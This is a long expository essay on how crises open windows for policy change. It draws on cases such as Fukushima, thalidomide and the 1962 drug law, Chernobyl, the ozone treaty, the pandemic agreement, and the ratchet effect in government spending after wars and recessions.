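Germany also already had a plan for leaving nuclear power. A government of Social Democrats and Greens had legislated for a gradual exit in 2002, and Merkel's coalition extended the reactors' lives by an average of twelve years in the autumn of 2010. That extension was less than six months old when the Fukushima accident happened, and the 2011 law put Germany roughly back on the 2002 timetable. A later government might have reversed the extension anyway, so the 2011 decision depended less on the accident than it seems to.

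### Crisis exploitation

The same accident can be a reason to close reactors in Germany and a reason to inspect them in France. *Crisis exploitation* (Boin, 't Hart and McConnell, 2009) explains such differences by starting from the point that the people who interpret a crisis have their own interests. Politicians want to avoid blame and keep or gain support. Supporters of a policy want to protect it, and critics want to replace it. Crisis exploitation is the deliberate use of a crisis for such purposes, through a contest between rival accounts of what happened.

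Rival accounts of a crisis differ over how serious it is and what caused it. An official can call it an unfortunate incident that needs no change in policy, while a critic calls it proof that something is badly wrong. On the cause, Boin and 't Hart distinguish accounts that blame something outside the system, such as the weather, a foreign power or world markets, from accounts that describe the crisis as a symptom of a deeper fault within it. Blaming an outside cause protects the people in charge and their policies, whereas a deeper fault suggests that someone should resign, that the policy should change, or both.

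After Fukushima, supporters of nuclear power could blame an extraordinary tsunami, an old plant and weak Japanese regulation, none of which France had. Opponents could reply that if a country as technically advanced as Japan could not prevent a meltdown, no country could be sure of doing so. Both accounts fit the facts reasonably well. The second was much better received in Germany, where more people already believed it.

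Inquiries into disasters tend to find earlier warnings that nobody acted on effectively, which makes it hard to sustain the claim, often made by governments, that nobody could have foreseen the disaster. Petridou and colleagues think it "at best, unrealistic" to claim that an organisation could not have prepared. They give the example of a restaurant that serves contaminated food. The supplier may have caused the contamination, but people expect the restaurant to have checks and the regulator to have enforced them, so all three may lose public trust.

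The theory is better at describing these contests than at predicting who will win. Boin and 't Hart acknowledge this, and the factors they list (the quality of the account, the skill of its promoters, the circumstances and the audience) cover nearly everything that could affect the outcome. They also observe, more specifically, that a long crisis makes it harder for any account to stay dominant. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments had to keep revising what they said about masks, school closures and the virus itself, which gradually weakened the authority many of them had at the start.

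Petridou and colleagues examine how policy entrepreneurs behave during crises. They classify crises as fast-burning or creeping, and entrepreneurs as proactive or reactive. They argue that acting during a crisis differs in important ways from the patient work of ordinary times. Entrepreneurs have less time and face more uncertainty, which changes what they can do.

Some of the cases they cite from earlier research show that a crisis can change policy in areas far removed from its cause. George W. Bush and Dick Cheney used the political climate after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to make the case for invading Iraq, although Iraq had not carried out the attacks. On a much smaller scale, health agencies had to coordinate more closely during the pandemic, and policy entrepreneurs used this to introduce new treatment services for people with drug addiction. A researcher who looked only for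 changes in counter-terrorism or pandemic policy would miss both cases.

### How long attention lasts

Whoever wins the argument has a limited time to use the victory. The classic account is by the economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, and the blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces much of it. Downs thought that public attention to most American domestic problems passes through five stages:

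1. The problem exists, and may be at its worst, but only experts and interest groups are alarmed.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which is also confident that someone can solve the problem quickly.
3. People gradually realise that a solution would be expensive and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. They become discouraged, feel threatened or get bored, and another issue usually takes over.
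5. The problem receives little attention, with occasional revivals.

Downs expected a problem to go through this cycle when most people do not suffer from it themselves, when the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and when it is no longer exciting to watch. Traffic congestion and smog were among his examples, because the cars that cause them also give millions of people the freedom to travel.

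The last stage differs from the first because the government may have created new agencies and programmes while attention was high. Downs believed that these almost always survive and often continue to have some effect. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, founded for President Lyndon Johnson's War on Poverty, which still existed after poverty had faded as a public issue.

Downs based all this on his own observation, not measurements. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested part of it using records of US federal government reorganisations. Peters and Hogwood counted 2,071 times the government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between March 1933 and July 1982, and sorted them by policy area and decade. Almost every area had a clear peak. Environmental policy had 67 per cent of its activity in the 1970s, and defence had 61 per cent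 in the 1940s. The peaks came during the period of greatest public concern or just after it.

Peters and Hogwood also found that activity fell after the peak but stayed above its earlier level, by an average of 66 per cent across five policy areas. The pattern holds for defence, international affairs and welfare, but the figures for education and transport do not support it. By their own figures, education peaked in the 1970s, the last decade they covered, so there is no later decade to compare. Transport had 22 events after its peak and 19 or 20 in each of the decades before, but the final "decade" runs to the middle of 1982, so the yearly rate was lower than before the peak.

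Downs's issue-attention cycle leaves open whether the public notices the cost of a solution before or after the government acts. If the cost becomes clear first, there may never be a law. If the government has already set up an agency, the agency will not disappear just because people have lost interest, since its staff and clients will defend it. An advocate therefore has good reason to act quickly in the cycle's second stage, when the public is alarmed and eager for a solution, though a law passed before anyone has thought about its cost may be a bad one.

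Figures grouped by decade cannot show whether public interest fades in weeks or years, and Downs said only that the length of the stages varies. Critics have also complained that his model has too many stages and neglects how attention can be sustained. Later disasters may sustain it, as each new spill after the Exxon Valdez brought the subject back into the news.

### Base rates

The broadest attempt to measure how often disasters improve policy is *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021). It is based on governments' reports under the Hyogo Framework, a 2005 United Nations agreement on reducing the risk from natural hazards. Each government scored its own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as early warning and preparedness. For the 85 countries with usable data, the researchers compared the change in each country's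 average score between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with the number and severity of its floods, storms, earthquakes and other hazards in the first period.

Countries that had suffered more did not improve more. The relationship was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative, whether the researchers looked at the number of events, deaths, people affected or economic losses. Allowing for national income, type of hazard and starting score did not change this. Chile and Japan both had economic losses far above their long-term averages. Chile reported the second-largest improvement of all 85 countries, but Japan reported none, even after the 2011 tsunami.

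Sixty-three of the 85 countries, or 74 per cent, reported some improvement, so in a country picked at random, reforms would probably be found after a recent flood. The comparison with less affected countries shows why it would be a mistake to credit the flood with those reforms.

The study has weaknesses, some of which would hide a real effect. Governments scored themselves. If a country reformed quickly after a disaster in 2008, its starting score would already include some of the improvement. The scores measured general preparedness, so they would probably not reflect Japan's new nuclear regulator at all.

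The measure of severity also makes the study less useful for understanding great national shocks. Nohrstedt and colleagues compared each country with its own past, so Australia counted as unusually hard hit after floods and storms killed 21 people, which gave it a fatality score almost three times its long-term average. Few of these events were focusing events in the way the sinking of the Titanic was. The result is good evidence that ordinary disasters do not reliably improve policy, but much weaker evidence about the rare ones that dominate the news for months.

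There is no trustworthy percentage for those cases, because they are few and no two are much alike. Someone who knows only that a serious disaster has happened should expect more hearings and more bills, but should not assume that policy will improve faster than it would have anyway. Faster improvement is more likely if organised advocates agree on a remedy and the decision-makers are sympathetic to it. The gun laws show that when opponents are in control, advocates may do better to use the window to defend existing rules.

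## Why proposals prepared in advance shape the response

Earthquake specialists gained more from disasters than hurricane specialists did, partly because they already agreed on what they wanted Congress to do. Milton Friedman thought something similar was true of crises in general.

### Friedman's argument

In the 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom* (Friedman, 1962), Friedman asked what use books like his were. He did not think they had changed the climate of opinion. No major American newspaper or news magazine had reviewed the book when it came out. He attributed the later shift towards free markets to experience, including inflation, high taxes, the Vietnam War and disappointing government programmes. Barry Goldwater lost the 1964 presidential election overwhelmingly, and Ronald Reagan won just as clearly in 1980 with what Friedman considered essentially the same programme.

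Friedman thought such books were still useful because they gave people something to argue about and, more importantly, kept options open. He reasoned that private and especially governmental arrangements have enormous inertia, so little changes until a crisis, and what people do then depends on the ideas already available. He concluded that thinkers like him should develop alternative policies early and keep them "alive and available" until a crisis forces politicians to consider what they had ruled out.

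An available idea will not necessarily win. Several are usually available, and Friedman did not say how people choose among them. His own proposals had modest success. The book listed fourteen government activities that he thought unjustified, and when he wrote the new preface only one, the peacetime draft, had ended. Congress had loosened another, the federal regulation of transport, for airlines and trucking but had not abolished it. Friedman admitted that on many of the rest the country had moved further from his principles.

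### Why a draft is worth so much in a crisis

An old proposal has an advantage in a crisis partly because specialists have had years to get used to it, a process Kingdon calls softening up. The other reasons are mostly practical. A minister who has to announce something within weeks cannot wait for a study. Even a moderate reform takes months to work out, because somebody has to decide whom it covers, write text that a court can apply, estimate the cost and find out who will object. If this work is already done, the proposal can go to the legislature at once, whereas people who start after the event have to do it while attention is falling.

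Uncertainty also helps the older proposal. Just after an accident, officials often do not know what caused it or how likely it is to happen again, so they cannot easily tell which remedy fits. They can still judge whether anyone has costed a measure, whether it works elsewhere and whether they trust the people recommending it. A proposal with a history does well on all three tests, even if it suits the crisis badly.

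Hall (1993) describes in *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* how British Treasury officials devised a new system of cash limits to control public spending before Labour took office in 1974. In 1974–75, spending rose by £4.9 billion more than the published plans could account for, and the officials presented their system to the chancellor as the solution. Hall notes that this is much what one would expect from the garbage can model.

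### Monetarism in Britain

Hall mainly examines a far larger change, in which monetarism replaced Keynesian economics as the guide to British policy. He distinguishes three sizes of policy change. In a first-order change, the government alters the setting of an instrument, such as an interest rate. In a second-order change, it adopts new instruments for the same goals, as it did with the cash limits. A third-order change also alters the goals and involves a new policy paradigm, Hall's term for the framework of ideas officials use to judge what the problems are, what they can aim for and which tools will work.

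Under the Keynesian paradigm, governments believed they could hold down unemployment by adjusting taxes and spending. Monetarists, of whom Friedman was the best known, held that the money supply drove inflation, and that government should control the growth of the money supply and leave unemployment to the labour market. In the 1970s British inflation and unemployment rose together, which the Keynesian framework could neither fully predict nor explain, and official forecasts failed. Governments tried limits on pay rises, which damaged relations with the trade unions, and in 1976 a run on the pound forced Britain to borrow from the International Monetary Fund.

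Monetarism was the most coherent and developed alternative at the time, and many American economists supported it. Its main rival came from a group of Cambridge economists, who lost credibility when some of their central predictions failed in 1975–76. British economists remained overwhelmingly Keynesian, including nearly all those in government. Monetarism reached power through a few influential journalists and Conservative politicians, and it appealed to them partly because it gave new reasons for things they already wanted, such as lower public spending and weaker unions. Hall thinks the collapse of Labour's pay policy in the winter of 1979 did more than monetarism's appeal to win Margaret Thatcher the election that May.

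Hall's best evidence for the value of a prepared doctrine is a comparison of Thatcher with Edward Heath, the Conservative prime minister from 1970 to 1974. Both promised lower inflation, lower taxes and a smaller role for the state. When unemployment rose and business and unions demanded economic stimulus, Heath gave way and Thatcher did not. The only economic theory available to Heath was Keynesian, and it supported the stimulus the lobbyists wanted. Thatcher had a developed theory that justified refusing. Hall adds that she had also learned from Heath's experience, and the two differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it suggests that a worked-out proposal gives its supporters arguments for sticking with it once it becomes unpopular, an advantage Friedman did not mention.

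The doctrine did not survive intact. In March 1980 the government set targets for the growth of M3, a broad measure of the money supply, but repeatedly missed them. By 1985 officials had persuaded ministers to all but abandon strict targets, although controlling inflation remained the priority. Pemberton and Oliver argue in *Learning and change in 20th-century British economic policy* that a paradigm can fail without being completely replaced, and that battles of ideas among administrators can matter as much as political ones. Carstensen, in *Of Paradigms and Power*, describes how prime ministers from John Major to David Cameron gradually reinterpreted the paradigm they had inherited.

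Britain's crisis also unfolded slowly. Monetarists had most of a decade to make their case while one policy after another failed, so their success is weak evidence about what happens in the few weeks after a sudden disaster.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

The American drug law of 1962 is a better test, because a sudden scandal revived a bill that already existed. Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee, had opened hearings on the drug industry in 1959, interested mainly in prices. But a former drug company executive testified that some of the industry's products didn't work. Since 1938 companies had needed to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but no law explicitly required proof that it was effective. Kefauver introduced a bill in 1961. The industry, the American Medical Association, many researchers and some of Kefauver's own party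 opposed it, as the historian John Swann recounts in the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*.

Thalidomide was a sedative sold in more than forty countries, and many women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects, often missing or shortened limbs, in roughly 10,000 children. It was not on sale in the United States at the time because Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept asking the company for better evidence that it was safe. The company had still given it to more than 1,000 American doctors as an experimental drug, and the country had 17 affected births, some to women who had obtained the drug abroad.

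A few American press reports in the spring of 1962 attracted little notice. In July, Kefauver and his staff leaked the story of Kelsey's refusal to the *Washington Post*, which put it on the front page. Tantibanchachai writes in *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* that Kefauver did this to revive a bill that was losing momentum. Kingdon compared policy entrepreneurs to surfers who cannot make the wave come, but Kefauver helped make this one. Congress passed the revised bill unanimously on 2 October, and President Kennedy signed it eight days later.

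The bill changed a great deal before it passed. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* describes how the agency drafted new provisions to prevent another thalidomide disaster. A company now had to wait for FDA approval before selling a new drug, instead of being free to sell it if the agency had not objected within 60 days. Patients in drug trials had to give informed consent. Most of the measures to increase price competition disappeared, according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases. One proposal Kefauver's committee had discussed would have cut the exclusive life of a new drug's patent from 17 years to three. The bill kept the requirement to prove effectiveness with well-controlled studies.

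The efficacy requirement had little to do with the scandal, because thalidomide was an effective sedative but a dangerous one. Two free-market publishers, the Cato Institute (2024) and Econlib, stress this mismatch, and Econlib adds that the existing safety rules had already caught the drug. They have a point, but they overstate the mismatch. The law also tightened control over experimental drugs, where the American system had failed. According to Swann, the FDA had sometimes held even before 1962 that a drug could not be safe unless it was effective, presumably because a patient who gets no benefit should not have to run any risk.

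The rule may have done harm. Tantibanchachai reports that the FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the law and 15.7 a year in the decade after it. Those figures alone do not show how many of the missing drugs would have helped anyone.

Time, in *Medicine* (1962), credited the law to the national shock rather than to Kefauver's three-year investigation. A senator interviewed for At Issue's *The Lesson of Thalidomide*, a television programme of the period, called the drug the "catalytic agent". Both accounts plausibly explain why the law passed, but the efficacy rule came out of the investigation. A recent article, *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, dismisses the act as "knee-jerk legislation". That phrase poorly describes a rule that senators had been discussing before most Americans had heard of thalidomide, though it fits the provisions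 the FDA added afterwards somewhat better.

The 1938 drug law had a similar history. Bills to strengthen the 1906 law had made little progress in Congress when, in the autumn of 1937, a company sold a medicine dissolved in a chemical related to antifreeze without testing it for safety. The medicine killed more than 100 people, and Congress then took the bills seriously.

### From Three Mile Island to Chernobyl

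On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left the area. The American regulator reformed operator training and emergency planning, and other countries sent observers and copied some of the changes. No treaty followed, because the harm had not crossed a border and the United States could correct the failings alone.

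In December 1979 the American nuclear industry founded and paid for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It set standards, inspected plants and shared the results with its members. A company that ran a plant badly had to face the managers of all the other companies, who knew that another accident anywhere would hurt them too.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body linked to the United Nations, was also expanding its safety work. From 1982 it sent expert teams to review plants when a government invited them. In 1984 and 1985 it issued voluntary guidelines on how countries should help each other after a nuclear accident and warn each other of one.

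Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish plant detected radiation two days later. No treaty obliged it to warn its neighbours. Over the summer, government experts meeting at the IAEA in Vienna used existing guidelines to draft two conventions, one on early notification and one on assistance. States adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

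The agency was a major reason for the speed. The Soviet Union was already a member, so there was no Cold War argument over who should host the talks. The agency's staff also knew both reactors and treaty drafting, which is unusual. By comparison, the 1997 treaty banning landmines took 14 months, even though its sponsors had chosen a fast procedure.

The two conventions also required rather little of governments. They oblige a government to report an accident, and they set out how others may help, but they contain no safety standards for reactors. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, which received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, the agency produced only a non-binding action plan.

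After the Chernobyl accident, nuclear operators from around the world formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989. They modelled it on INPO, which the American industry had created after Three Mile Island, with similar peer reviews and exchange of performance data. INPO was a ready model, and it had an advantage over untested proposals because American plants had worked with it for years and foreign operators could ask them about their experience.

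### The ozone layer

Governments had even more in place before they agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The chemical industry lobbied against regulation for the next ten years, but the UN Environment Programme kept governments talking. In March 1985 they adopted the Vienna Convention, which provided for research and cooperation but did not require them to cut CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

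Diplomats could attach binding limits to the Vienna Convention as a protocol without creating a new forum. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had worked on substitutes and came to see a market for them, so it went from being the strongest opponent of regulation to supporting it. Not every substitute was ready in 1987, so the Montreal Protocol began with a plan to halve consumption of the main CFCs and let the parties tighten the limits later, which they did. Every country has since ratified it, and the world has phased out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

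President Reagan generally disliked regulation, but the United States pushed for a strong treaty, in part because the scientific evidence had convinced his secretary of state, George Shultz. The ozone hole added urgency, but it is hard to say how much the treaty depended on it. Negotiations began before anyone reported the hole, and scientists had not settled its cause when governments signed the protocol. As with the lifeboat rules, the shock may have strengthened and hastened an agreement that would have come in some form anyway.

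### The pandemic agreement

The response to Covid-19 shows that preparation has limits. The World Health Organization (WHO) had existed since 1948, and its members had strengthened their rules on reporting outbreaks after the SARS epidemic of 2003. By 2020, WHO also had a working model in its influenza scheme, under which countries submit virus samples in exchange for fairer access to vaccines.

WHO member states agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty in December 2021, almost two years after the outbreak began. According to WHO, they adopted it on 20 May 2025. According to NPR's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026), countries reached that agreement only by postponing the most contentious part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, and the treaty has not yet taken effect.

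The dispute over the annex is about access to pathogen data and vaccines in the next pandemic. Richer countries want scientists everywhere to have fast access to data on new pathogens, and can point to January 2020, when Chinese scientists published the virus's genome and vaccine developers started work quickly. Poorer countries shared data and then waited for vaccines, while rich countries bought enough to cover their populations several times over. They want guarantees before they share again, such as a closed database whose users must sign a contract with WHO. Richer countries have accepted that 20 per cent of the vaccines made in a pandemic emergency should go to WHO, but they have not accepted that data users should have to agree to conditions first.

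James Love, director of the non-profit Knowledge Ecology International, has proposed leaving the data open and requiring a contract only when a company wants to sell a resulting product. Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network, another non-profit, replies that by then the company could refuse to sign one. The negotiators have enough proposals, but each one moves bargaining power from one group of countries to another, and better drafting cannot change that.

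By July 2026, seven rounds of talks on the annex had ended without a breakthrough (BSS, *Pandemic treaty talks roll on into September*, 2026). In September, one of the treaty's architects warned about the consequences of delay (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026), but some delegations saw no reason to rush when so much was at stake (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). Brazil's ambassador reported considerable progress on both access and benefits in the November round (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026), and governments now aim to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). The United States, which has left WHO, is not taking part and is making its own deals with individual countries.

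There was also no pandemic treaty text ready in early 2020, when fear of the virus was greatest, and governments adopted one only two years after WHO declared the global emergency over. But even with a text ready, governments would still have had to agree on how to divide scarce vaccines between countries, a problem the Chernobyl conventions never had to address.

### Klein's objection

The journalist Naomi Klein objects to Friedman's advice because she thinks it works. In *The Shock Doctrine* (2007), she argued that free-market economists and their political allies used coups, wars and disasters to push through privatisation, deregulation and spending cuts that people would have refused if they had not been in shock. Before the 1973 coup in Chile, economists trained at the University of Chicago, where Friedman taught, had written a long economic programme, which was ready for the generals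 when they took power. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Friedman wrote that the tragedy was also an opportunity to reform education radically, and officials later replaced most of the city's public schools with charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run.

On this view, a prepared proposal is both effective and dangerous because its drafters have had years to perfect it, while everyone else has a few days to read it. Critics of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, made much the same complaint.

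The best-known reply to Klein is *The Klein Doctrine* (2008), by Johan Norberg of the Cato Institute. Norberg argued that Klein had misread Friedman, who often preferred gradual reform and wanted the public to know about it in advance. He also disputed her history. For example, Klein presented the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square as a means of forcing market reforms on China, but Norberg pointed out that reform stalled for several years afterwards.

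Klein also argued that victory in the 1982 Falklands War gave Thatcher the political cover for a radical economic programme. Hall's dates are evidence against this for monetary policy, because the government announced its targets in March 1980, before the war and less than a year after winning an election. The largest privatisations did come after the war. But if Higgs is right that crises usually enlarge government, they are an unlikely way to shrink it.

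None of these replies quite answers the democratic worry, which applies to any cause. Kefauver's supporters and environmental campaigners also used alarm to pass what they had failed to pass before. It matters more whether the public could examine the proposal beforehand and reverse it later. Kefauver's critics could study the hearings and the 1961 bill well before the scandal, and later Congresses could repeal the law. Chileans could neither debate their new economic programme nor vote out the people who imposed it. Klein's objection is therefore strongest against plans kept private until a crisis.

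### Does preparation cause success?

Most of these cases are famous because they ended in a law or treaty, so they have the same selection bias as lists of famous disasters. Specialists also produce so many proposals that one is likely to resemble whatever passes.

Comparing proposals that went through the same crisis gives better evidence. Kefauver's investigation produced both the efficacy rule and the price measures, and the thalidomide scandal revived the bill that contained them. Congress kept the rule and dropped most of the price measures. Both had been prepared in advance, so preparation cannot explain the difference. Voters frightened by a dangerous drug could easily see the efficacy rule as protection, whereas cheaper medicines had no obvious connection to the scandal.

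Even without Kefauver, Congress would very probably have passed some law on drug testing, given the public alarm, and the FDA was able to draft safety provisions quickly. It seems much less likely that anyone else would have thought to require proof of effectiveness that summer. If no one would have, Kefauver's preparation accounts for the act's most important rule.

The nuclear cases suggest that preparation is neither sufficient nor always necessary. The IAEA already existed at the time of all three major accidents, but only Chernobyl led quickly to treaties. The industry created INPO within nine months of Three Mile Island, apparently without a long-standing blueprint, and did not need legislative approval.

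A count of the prepared proposals that were never adopted in a crisis would settle how much preparation matters, but nobody has one. Friedman's list of fourteen proposals is a rare partial count, because he published it before he knew which ones would be adopted. About twenty years later, after a good deal of war and inflation, only one had been.

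## Why government stays larger after a crisis

Friedman hoped that crises would give people a chance to shrink government, but most research on the lasting effects of crises is about why government grows. This research began with the study of British public spending, which rose enormously in both world wars and fell only partway back afterwards.

### The displacement effect

In the late nineteenth century, the German economist Adolph Wagner argued that as a society progresses, state activity grows faster than output. British government spending did grow faster than output over the following decades, but Peacock and Wiseman (1961), in *Determinants of Government Expenditure*, pointed out that it grew in steps. They compared a chart of this spending to mountain ranges separated by plateaus, each plateau higher than the last. The highest peaks occurred during the two world wars.

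Peacock and Wiseman argue that citizens' ideas about what government should provide can differ from their ideas about how much tax is reasonable. In quiet times, people's sense of a tolerable tax hardly changes, and it holds spending down even if many of them would like more services. In a war, they accept taxes they would have refused before. By the time it ends, they are used to paying, and the government can afford things it had wanted to do for years. Peacock and Wiseman called this the displacement effect. The British budget of 1950 imposed taxes that would have been unthinkable before the war, yet nobody seriously proposed returning to prewar levels.

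Some spending continues after a war because war pensions still have to be paid, and because a government that has taken over services from charities may be unable to hand them back. Spending also tends to move from local to central government, because the central government runs the war and collects the new taxes.

In *The Growth in Government Expenditure and National Income* (1961), Peacock and Wiseman calculated that British government spending was 13 per cent of national product in 1910, 26 per cent in 1920 and still 24 per cent in 1928. The share was 30 per cent in 1938 and 37 per cent in 1955.

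Spending did return to its prewar level after the Napoleonic Wars. It rose from 11 per cent of national product in 1792 to 29 per cent in 1814, and was back at 11 per cent by 1841. The governments of the time knew that war could raise spending permanently and worked to prevent it, and nearly everyone in politics agreed that government should cost as little as possible. Displacement therefore depends on what people think government is for. Peacock and Wiseman accepted that displacement could even lower spending, although they found no example in Britain after 1890.

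### Higgs's five stages

Higgs divided a ratchet into five stages. Government grows at its ordinary pace, expands suddenly when a crisis comes, stays large while the crisis lasts, shrinks when it ends, and then resumes ordinary growth from a higher starting point.

A crisis has a ratchet effect only if government, after shrinking from its crisis peak, remains larger than ordinary growth would have made it by then. The difference also has to last. If government grew more slowly after the crisis than before it, it would eventually be no larger than it would have been without the crisis, and the effect would have been temporary.

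Higgs raised the possibility that crises keep the ordinary growth of government going, though he did not claim that they cause all government growth. Several scholars have argued that high wartime taxes prepared citizens to pay for the welfare state after the Second World War. If so, government would have grown more slowly without the wars than its earlier trend suggests, and comparing its actual growth with that trend understates the wars' effect.

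### Size and scope

Higgs cared about growth in the scope of government's authority over economic decisions more than growth in its size. A government that doubles its army by offering better pay becomes bigger, but it is doing something it always did. If it conscripts the soldiers instead, it also gains power over people's working lives. The budget is a poor measure of scope because a government can pay conscripts less than it would have to pay volunteers.

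He also uses their low cost to the government to explain why its scope expands in a crisis. Frightened people want the government to act at once and have little patience for debate, so officials have unusual freedom. But the public still has to bear the cost, and its support falls as people notice what they are paying. People easily notice a tax bill, but if the government drafts soldiers, caps prices and orders factories to supply it first, much of the cost falls on people who never receive a bill.

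The usual defence of wartime controls is that markets move too slowly for a major war. Higgs replied that the labour and materials must have existed, since the government got them. He conceded that buying them at market prices might have cost more than any tax could raise, but took this to mean that the government valued the war effort more than its citizens did. That doesn't quite follow, because someone may badly want the war won and still hold out for a high price, hoping that others will do the fighting.

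### What keeps government from shrinking back

The most familiar explanation for why government doesn't shrink all the way back after a crisis is that the staff and clients of new agencies defend them. The cost to each taxpayer is usually too small to provoke much opposition. Higgs accepted this explanation but thought it incomplete. A politician can build a career on exposing waste, as Senator William Proxmire did with his mocking Golden Fleece Awards. If a costly programme is well known and nobody attacks it, perhaps most voters don't mind it.

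Court precedents can outlast the crises that produced them. In 1916 Congress averted a national rail strike with the Adamson Act, which in effect raised railway workers' pay without letting the companies charge more. The Supreme Court upheld the act five to four. In 1934, long after the strike threat had passed, the Court drew on that decision to uphold a Minnesota law that gave struggling borrowers more time before foreclosure.

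American labour law shows that a crisis measure can also return after being dropped. In 1918 the War Labor Board supported workers' right to join unions and bargain collectively, in order to keep war production going. The board closed after the war, but in 1933 Congress wrote almost the same rights into the National Industrial Recovery Act, partly, in Higgs's view, to get unions to accept a law that let industries form cartels. The Supreme Court struck that law down in 1935, and Senator Robert Wagner quickly got the rights enacted again in the National Labor Relations Act. By then unions were a large organised group with a strong interest in keeping those rights.

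Higgs gave most weight to ideology. Conservatives had warned that economic controls would lead to tyranny, but Americans found that the government could ration rubber without interfering with churches, newspapers or elections. The controls became less irritating as officials got better at running them, and many people built good careers under them. Higgs compared this to technology, where firms mostly learn to improve the techniques they already use and so have more reason to keep using them.

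Grover Cleveland kept the gold standard in the 1890s, but Franklin Roosevelt abandoned it in 1933 and 1934. Higgs suggested that wartime limits on gold exports might explain the change, because they had made government interference familiar. He proposed testing this hypothesis by searching private papers and congressional debates for anyone who cited the wartime experience.

### How much stays

One can express how much of a crisis expansion remains as a retained share:

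retained share = (settled level − expected trend) / (peak − expected trend)

Suppose, for illustration, that spending is 10 before a crisis, 40 at its peak and 16 afterwards. Compared with the pre-crisis level, 6 of the extra 30 remains, or 20 per cent. If spending would have risen to 12 without the crisis, only 4 of the extra 28 remains, or 14 per cent. If it would have risen to 16 anyway, the crisis caused no lasting increase.

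Statisticians can look up the peak and the settled level, but they have to estimate the trend, and the retained share depends heavily on that estimate. Peacock and Wiseman noted that British government spending was rising so fast just before the First World War that, if it had continued at that pace, it would have reached about the same share of output by 1955 as it actually did. Measured against that trend, Britain's retained share from the two world wars is close to zero. But they also argued that nobody can know what would have happened without the wars.

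The table applies the formula to US federal spending as a percentage of GDP, using the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Federal Net Outlays as Percent of Gross Domestic Product*. The expected level is the level before each crisis, which assumes no trend.

| Crisis | Before | Peak | Afterwards | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 3.0 (1929) | 9.8 (1934) | 9.2 (1940) | 91% |
| Second World War | 9.2 (1940) | 40.7 (1944) | 14.2 (1950) | 16% |
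| Financial crisis | 18.9 (2007) | 24.3 (2009) | 19.9 (2014) | 19% |
| COVID-19 | 20.6 (2019) | 30.7 (2020) | 22.8 (2025) | 21% |

The series starts too late to cover the First World War. In dollars, federal spending rose from $713 million in 1916 to $18.5 billion in 1919, then fell to $3.3 billion in 1922. About 14 per cent of the increase remained, but the budget was more than four times as large as in 1916, while prices had risen by only about half.

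Federal spending rose as a share of GDP during the Depression and hardly fell back. Part of the initial rise came from the collapse of the economy. GDP fell by 41 per cent between 1930 and 1933, so even an unchanged budget would have taken a much larger share. But the shrinking economy cannot explain why the share was still nearly three times as large in 1940 as in 1930, because GDP in dollars had almost returned to its 1930 level by then.

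For the Second World War, the retained share depends heavily on the year chosen as the settled level. Spending fell to 10.8 per cent of GDP in 1948, which gives a retained share of only 5 per cent. By 1950 spending was 14.2 per cent of GDP, but the Cold War had begun. If the rise from 1929 to 1940 had continued at the same pace, spending would have reached 14.8 per cent by 1950, slightly more than it did. That trend is a poor guide to ordinary growth because it mostly covers the Depression. Leaving the Depression out would mean guessing what the 1940s would have been like without either crisis.

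A low retained share can still be a lot of money after a very high peak. The five percentage points of GDP that remained in 1950 were more than all federal spending in 1929.

Taxes fell much less than spending after the Second World War, as the displacement effect predicts. According to govinfo's *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2008, Historical Tables*, federal receipts rose from 6.8 per cent of GDP in 1940 to 20.9 per cent in 1944 and were 14.4 per cent in 1950. Receipts therefore kept 54 per cent of their wartime rise, against 17 per cent for spending in the same tables. From 1951 to 2006 receipts never fell below 16 per cent of GDP.

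The government's main sources of revenue also changed. It relied mostly on customs and excise duties until 1917, according to the Tax Foundation, and on income and payroll taxes after 1945. As military spending fell, part of the revenue went to individuals, for example through veterans' benefits and larger Social Security pensions.

### Tests over time

Researchers who tried to separate ratchets from the trend have found fewer ratchets than the charts suggest. Richard Musgrave concluded in 1969 that displacement lasted only briefly in Britain and West Germany after the world wars and was weaker in the United States, according to Perlego's textbook *Public Expenditure*.

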